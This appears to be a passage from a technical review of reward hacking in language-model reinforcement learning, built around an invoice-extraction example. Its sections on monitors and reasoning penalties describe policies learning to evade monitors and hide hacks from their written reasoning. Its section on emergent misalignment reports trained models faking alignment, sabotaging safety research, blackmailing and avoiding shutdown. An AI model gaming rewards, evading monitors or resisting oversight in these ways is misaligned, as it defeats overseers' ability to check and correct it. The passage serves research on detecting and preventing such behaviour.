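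Their experiments are stronger evidence. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also improved with random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. However, they report signs of benchmark contamination in both DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama base model, so this comparison does not rule out memorisation.

#### Contamination

*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall MATH-500. The model could often complete that benchmark's problems when given only their beginnings, but it could complete none from a newer benchmark. The researchers then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model.

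Contamination is not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also generated new arithmetic problems and trained OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in its original training. One checkpoint from soon after the developers switched to more task-focused data solved 13.5% of the problems. Random rewards raised this by 26.8 points on average, mainly because four of eight runs reached 59.0% to 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints from this later phase, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10.

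The model's existing abilities matter. When Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, the later one gained more. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy was as high as 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% in any evaluation without it. No one has yet established how random updates bring out these abilities, or why they do so in only some runs.

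#### Controls

Each explanation suggests a control for anyone who wants to credit an improvement to the reward:

- A run with random rewards, using the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps, measures what training does without information. Because such runs vary widely, it needs several seeds.
- A run that rewards only the format measures how much comes from learning to present answers. For invoices, it would accept any valid JSON.
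- A test newer than the model rules out memorised answers. Recent invoices from suppliers absent from the training data would serve.
- A second model family shows whether the reward works without one model's particular habits.

The comparison should also include the untrained model with its best prompt. On MATH-500, training with the correct reward scored 7.7 points higher than training with the random reward and 15.3 points higher than training with the format reward. The 7.7-point difference is the better estimate of what correct verdicts added, and it is about a quarter of the reported gain.

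### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and the builder knows their rates, a formula can remove their average effect. Subtracting the false positive rate (FPR) from the emitted reward r and dividing by J gives

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

The corrected reward averages 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. For the LLM judge with a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, an accepted answer would get 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. The gap between the two values is 1/J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The gap is about 2 here but would be 10 if J were 0.1, so a nearly uninformative reward function produces very noisy updates.

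This is the backward correction. A forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). One way to construct it is to weight answers by

$$w = \begin{cases} \text{FNR} & \text{if accepted} \\ -(1-\text{FNR}) & \text{if rejected} \end{cases}$$

Right answers then get an average weight of 0 and wrong answers get −J, so the update points in the correct direction on average. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small model. Both kinds of correction must be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

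Cai and colleagues' forward correction raised their result from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models. Egashira and colleagues say that Cai's correction effectively changes the learning rate. If so, it speeds up delayed learning without adding information.

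The forward correction failed on wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive, but in the invoice run, a correction based on the initial false positive rate of 10% would have given wrong outputs an average reward of (0.95 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.94 by step 500, instead of 0.

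### Monitors that flag suspect answers

For exploits that are hard to describe in a rule, a builder can add a monitor, a second program that flags suspicious answers during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested two monitors, an LLM judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. They trained Qwen3-4B, mostly on programming tasks whose tests it could bypass, with ten runs per setting. The policy answered without writing any reasoning, so the experiments do not cover penalties on written reasoning, which can teach a policy to obscure its reasoning.

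Without a monitor, the policy exploited the loophole in every run on the standard problems. Penalising flagged answers was not enough to prevent this in most runs, because the policy learned to produce answers that the monitor missed. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, but erred at random, did at least as well as the real ones. With the 90% monitor, exploiting the loophole received an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and the monitor's errors had no pattern for the policy to learn.

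Accuracy before training was again a poor predictor, as four judges did similarly well on a fixed test but the more capable ones were generally more reliable during training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. In three runs, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in those runs fell by 30% to 34%, so a second judge is not an independent check on the first.

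How the reward function uses the flags also matters. Weak or rare penalties did not stop the exploit. Stronger ones suppressed it more often but increased the pressure on the policy to evade the monitor. With the strongest graded penalty, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them kept the policy from changing its activations to evade the probe, though the policy still exploited cases that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping flagged answers brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

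Even without a monitor, the policy was less likely to exploit the loophole when the problems were easier. When the untrained model could solve 49% of the problems instead of 20%, the policy exploited the loophole in 60% of runs instead of 100%, and about 70 steps later on average.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems and more sensitive thresholds with either stronger judges or a probe whose flagged answers they dropped. In medical conversations, the improved judge reduced flattering but wrong agreement by 23.2 points without lowering performance. In biography writing, it reduced invented facts by 86.2 points, compared with only 9 for the improved probe. These results come from one small model, and no method worked fully in every environment without some loss of performance.

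### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty can limit an exploit that the original model rarely produces, but it also slows the learning of rare correct answers. In the simplest case, the best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the model cannot read a certain invoice, and 1 in 1,000 of its outputs triggers a false positive. Training would raise that share to only 0.7% with a penalty β of 0.5, but to 96% with a β of 0.1. On another invoice, which the model reads correctly 5% of the time, the stronger penalty would also hold the share of correct outputs to 28%. GRPO rescales rewards, so the exact values will differ, but a stronger penalty will still limit the growth of both false positives and correct outputs.

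Wong and colleagues used a KL penalty in all their runs, but it did not prevent the exploit, nor did it protect the LLM judges discussed earlier. The penalty also lowers final accuracy when errors are random, so it is at best an additional safeguard.

Early stopping helps when the policy learns something useful before it starts exploiting the reward. In published runs, the training reward and the true score diverged at around step 250 with the train puzzles and step 450 with the fine-tuned mathematics judge. A team that evaluated only at the end of such a run would miss the best checkpoint. Early stopping helps much less if the reward saturates almost immediately, as it did by about step 50 in the arithmetic task with the 10% tolerance.

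### Repairing the checker and restarting

Once the builder understands the exploit, fixing the checker is better than monitoring for the exploit. In the invoice run, the checker could reject any line item whose description and amount do not appear on the invoice. The team should repeat the earlier audit on the new checker and include outputs from the latest checkpoint, because it often produces the exploit.

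Correcting a reward can reduce exploits without making the task harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models using software tools in which stricter graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged. But that study tested models that had finished training, and a policy still in training may learn to exploit a remaining weakness.

Restarting from the original model is safest because it was never trained on the flawed reward. If that costs too much, the team can use an early checkpoint such as step 100, where adjustment lines are still rare. If the team continued from step 500, the policy would first have to unlearn them. Alternating the flawed reward with a trusted check is a weaker remedy, since policies usually kept the trigger.

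### Hacking inherited from earlier training data

A restart can fail if examples of the exploit remain in the supervised training data. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first learned from another model's answers, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. During reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all. Without the supervised stage, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true reward levelled off instead of collapsing.

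The invoice team could easily create such data by using accepted outputs from step 200 as examples for a new model. Adjustment lines appear in 4% of all outputs at that step. If the checker accepts every output with these lines, they appear in about 5% of accepted outputs, four times the share in the experiment. Khalifa and colleagues removed the inherited hacking by selecting examples with the true reward instead of the flawed one. The invoice team should likewise keep only outputs that match the accountants' references.

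## When the reward measures the wrong thing

A reward function can fail by scoring outputs incorrectly or by accurately measuring the wrong thing. A more accurate checker fixes only the first problem, while the second requires a different criterion.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) retells the case of a boat-racing game in which the trained agent drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The game counted the points correctly, but points were a poor measure of racing. The invoice run with the "Adjustment" lines went wrong in the same way. The amounts did add up, so even a flawless test for that would have accepted the invented lines. The logic checker that accepted lists of trains and the medical rubrics that mostly rewarded extra content also had the wrong criteria.

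Comparing a bad output that got a high reward with the written criterion shows which fault the reward has. If the output fails the criterion, the checker has a bug or the judge made a mistake. If the output meets it, the criterion measures the wrong thing, and better code or a stronger judge would give the same score.

An audit can miss a wrong criterion if the people who label the outputs apply it too. If accountants check only whether the amounts add up, as the checker does, they will always agree with it, and J will be 1. They should instead decide whether they would enter the output in the books.

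### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of a reward that training can turn against its purpose. Let V be the average reward that a policy earns, measured either by the proxy (the reward used in training) or by the intended reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{intended}}(\pi') < V_{\text{intended}}(\pi)$$

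Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the intended one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the intended reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, but the same numbers work for invoice fields. Suppose the supplier, date and total are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points to the company, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy gives 2 points to an output with only the supplier and date right, which is worth 2.5, and 1 point to an output with only the total right, which is worth 3. It therefore scores the less useful output higher. If the total were worth 2 points instead of 3, the proxy would never score a less useful output above a more useful one.

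Leaving fields out of the proxy can also be safe or unsafe. If the supplier, date and total are equally valuable, a proxy that checks only the supplier and date never scores a worse output above a better one, although it sometimes scores them equally. A proxy that checks only the date scores an output with only the date right above a better one that has the right supplier and total but the wrong date.

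These comparisons assume that a policy always gets a field right or always gets it wrong. Real policies get fields right some of the time, which makes the first of these omissions unsafe too. Suppose one policy reads the supplier correctly 40% of the time and nothing else, and another always reads the total correctly but nothing else. A proxy that ignores the total gives the first policy 0.4 and the second 0, while their intended rewards are 0.4 and 1.

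Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over all stochastic policies, which can choose their answers at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A proxy that is the same for every policy provides no training signal.

For a model that writes one answer per prompt, suppose two policies earn the same proxy reward, but the first earns a higher intended reward. Mixing a few higher-scoring answers into the second policy lifts its proxy reward above the first's, while its intended reward stays lower if the change is small enough. If the second policy already has the highest possible proxy reward, mixing a few low-scoring answers into the first has the same effect. Any tie that the intended reward would break therefore makes the proxy and intended rewards a hackable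 pair. Because average reward is a weighted sum of the answers' rewards, only a rescaled copy of the intended reward avoids all such ties without reversing the order. On a single prompt, GRPO would compute the same advantages from that copy as from the intended reward.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly the best under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still allow small changes in every direction, which is all the proof requires.

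With a finite list of policies, there is usually a useful proxy that is simpler than the intended reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this second theorem, which fails when all the policies lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the only way to simplify the correct ranking is to score them equally, and the proxy then no longer distinguishes them. The finite case resembles choosing among a few saved checkpoints. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and the builder's own reward may not be one.

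### What this means for limited training

Training on a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful step exists anywhere among the possible policies, but training may never take that step. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also covers excellent policies with a low proxy reward, which training is unlikely to find. In experiments they cite by Pan and colleagues, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

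*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the standard too restrictive. It argues that a definition should cover only proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a level of intended reward below which the result counts as hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues instead define hacking as a period in training when the part of the score due to the judge's biases rises while true quality stays flat or falls. Although nobody can compare all possible policies, a builder can monitor for this pattern with a trusted check.

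Early stopping and a KL penalty keep the policy near its starting point, which limits how far the average intended reward can fall. They don't rule out a fall, because the theorem applies even in a small neighbourhood of the starting point, where the policy can still change in every direction. For example, if the intended reward ranges from −3 to 1 and training shifts 5% of the policy's probability from some answers to others, the average intended reward can fall by at most 0.05 × 4 = 0.2.

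Some guarantees are possible when only two policies need to be compared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable for one pair, the reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired proxy. A builder without such a proof can have people assess the same kind of pair, the original model and the trained model, on new invoices.

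Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the damage grows in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, called the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in gold score followed

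$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The first formula describes picking the best of n samples, and the second describes reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise and then fall. The gain from picking the best of n peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance, while the gain from reinforcement learning is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Larger reward models raised the peak, and a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

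These smooth curves describe learned reward models, whose errors are spread over many kinds of answers. A program with a single exploitable error can behave differently. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. A curve fitted to the first half of such a run would not predict the collapse.

### When guessing pays better than admitting uncertainty

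Exact match scores answers reliably when the references are correct, and according to Gupta and Joshi, one paper on training with process rewards calls it unhackable. But it gives 0 both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". If the policy has any chance p of being right, guessing has an expected reward of p and abstaining gets 0, so guessing is always the better strategy.

Suppose a stain covers part of the total on an invoice, and the schema allows `null` for a field the model cannot read. An accountant would much rather see `null` than an invented amount. But an exact-match reward trains the policy to invent one, because it rewards only the occasional correct guess.

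*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that always guesses outranks an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. The paper proposes subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions.

The same rule works as a training reward. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p, the probability of being right, exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold, the same as for uncertain line items with a fixed penalty, is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. The builder can derive L from costs. If a correct automatic entry saves 2 euros of a clerk's time, and finding and correcting a wrong one costs 18 euros, L should be 9.

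Take a group of eight outputs for the stained invoice, with two right totals, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The advantages under GRPO are:

| Output | Exact match | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right total | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.26 |
| `null` | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| Wrong total | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.98 |

Exact match makes abstaining less likely, while either penalty makes it more likely. A correct total still gets the highest advantage in every column, so training still pushes the policy to read more accurately.

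As with line items, a high penalty can stop a weak policy from attempting answers. If the policy is right 20% of the time and L is 3, an attempt scores −2.2 on average. The builder can start with a low L and raise it as accuracy improves. The search agents that stopped answering under F1 needed a small penalty for missing answers, so the right incentive depends on which mistake is becoming more common. If the starting policy never abstains, it needs an instruction or a few supervised examples, because GRPO cannot reinforce an output that never occurs.

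Errors in the checker shift the threshold. If an answer has probability p of being right, the checker accepts it with probability FPR + Jp. With the error rates from the earlier audit, 1% false positives and 12% false negatives, J is 0.87. For L = 3, answering then has a higher expected reward than returning `null` only when confidence is above (0.75 − 0.01) / 0.87, or 85%, instead of 75%. The policy would return `null` for some invoices that the company wants it to answer.

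#### Rewarding honest confidence

A fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state its confidence q along with the answer. The reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence but only −0.01 with 10%.

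If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

The policy therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence accurately. Without the first term, the reward would be the Brier score alone, and the policy could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

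In experiments, this reward made stated confidence much more accurate than ordinary correctness rewards did, with about the same share of right answers. For invoices, the company could send every total below 90% confidence to a clerk and change that limit later without retraining. But the policy learns to predict whether the checker will accept an answer rather than whether the answer is right. If the checker rejects 12% of right answers at random, a policy that is always right earns the most by stating 88% confidence.

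### Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

A reward for the final answer does not measure how the model got there. Suppose the policy finds the total of the example invoice by adding 19% tax to 1,000 euros instead of reading the printed amount. It gets 1,190 euros and receives the full reward. On an invoice for 1,000 euros' worth of books, which Germany taxes at 7%, the same method gives 1,190 euros instead of 1,070. GRPO gives this shortcut the same advantage as reading the printed amount whenever both lead to the right total.

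Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. If the company only needs correct totals, the reasoning matters only because a bad method will fail on other invoices. The best remedy is to add training examples where the shortcut and the proper method give different totals, such as invoices with reduced tax rates, discounts or delivery charges. If the reasoning is itself the product, as in a proof or an explanation for an auditor, the reward has to score it.

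Process reward models, which are trained to score individual reasoning steps, can reward the appearance of good reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which merely rephrasing a policy's answers erased 43% of the reward it had gained from training against such a model. In another study, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

A narrower check is often safer. The invoice model could return the exact text it took the total from, and a program could confirm that this text appears on the invoice next to a label such as "amount due". This doesn't verify the model's reasoning, but the tax shortcut would fail on any invoice where the calculated total is not printed.

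### Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

Another remedy is to penalise the model for openly planning a shortcut in its reasoning. This is meant to prevent shortcuts, but the penalty depends only on whether the model mentions them.

Google estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

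If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have seen a slight improvement.

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But this is one small run with one comparison, and the size of the effect could differ in other models.

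A simple precaution is to give the reward function only the finished output, in this case the JSON. A separate program can log the reasoning for people or monitors to read. If a monitor finds a shortcut in the reasoning, the builder can repair the checker without making the monitor's verdict part of the reward.

### Whether learned reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

A wrong reward may also change how a model behaves outside its task. Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to misconduct in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

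MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known case in November 2025, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. As Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise it in *Shallow Beliefs*, the researchers trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The researchers had told the models about the loopholes, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find loopholes unaided.

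In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the scoring method in harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The model then gamed new tasks too, and sometimes gave harmful advice or tried to avoid being shut down. But it learned by imitating written examples instead of finding loopholes through trial and reward, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

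#### A replication with an open model

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so a proper solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to pass anyway, such as ending the program before any test ran. They trained the model with GRPO for 24 steps, with five runs per setting.

They then measured misconduct in three ways. An automated auditor held conversations designed to provoke misconduct and rated eight aspects of the model's behaviour. In a second test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In a third, it could frame a colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role. The overall score is the average of these ten measures.

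Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack, and only in runs where it did. The final scores in those runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.36.

#### Changing the instructions

Inoculation prompting was the mitigation that worked best in Anthropic's study. The model is trained with instructions that permit exploiting the tests. One version used by Jose and Stastny includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to hack, but its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never hacked. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to follow unusual instructions instead of learning to disobey them.

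The researchers also tried to convey this message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers. The model's answers then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, higher than without the documents. A model's statements about hacking are therefore a poor guide to how training on a faulty reward will affect it.

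The evidence for changed instructions is mixed. Jose and Stastny report that in 2026 Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to replicate Anthropic's results and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises another objection, that common interventions can hide the misconduct until something in the context triggers it. Anyone who uses this method should therefore test the trained model both with and without the training instructions.

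Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and language models judged the misconduct in invented scenarios. Their task also gave the model no honest way to earn a reward. An invoice model that adds "Adjustment" lines can earn rewards by reading invoices correctly and has received no hints about cheating, so its training may not have the same effect. Either way, changing the instructions would not make the invoice model more useful, because the faulty reward would remain. In the replication, the models exploited the tests in nearly 100% of their answers by the end of training, with or without the artificial documents.
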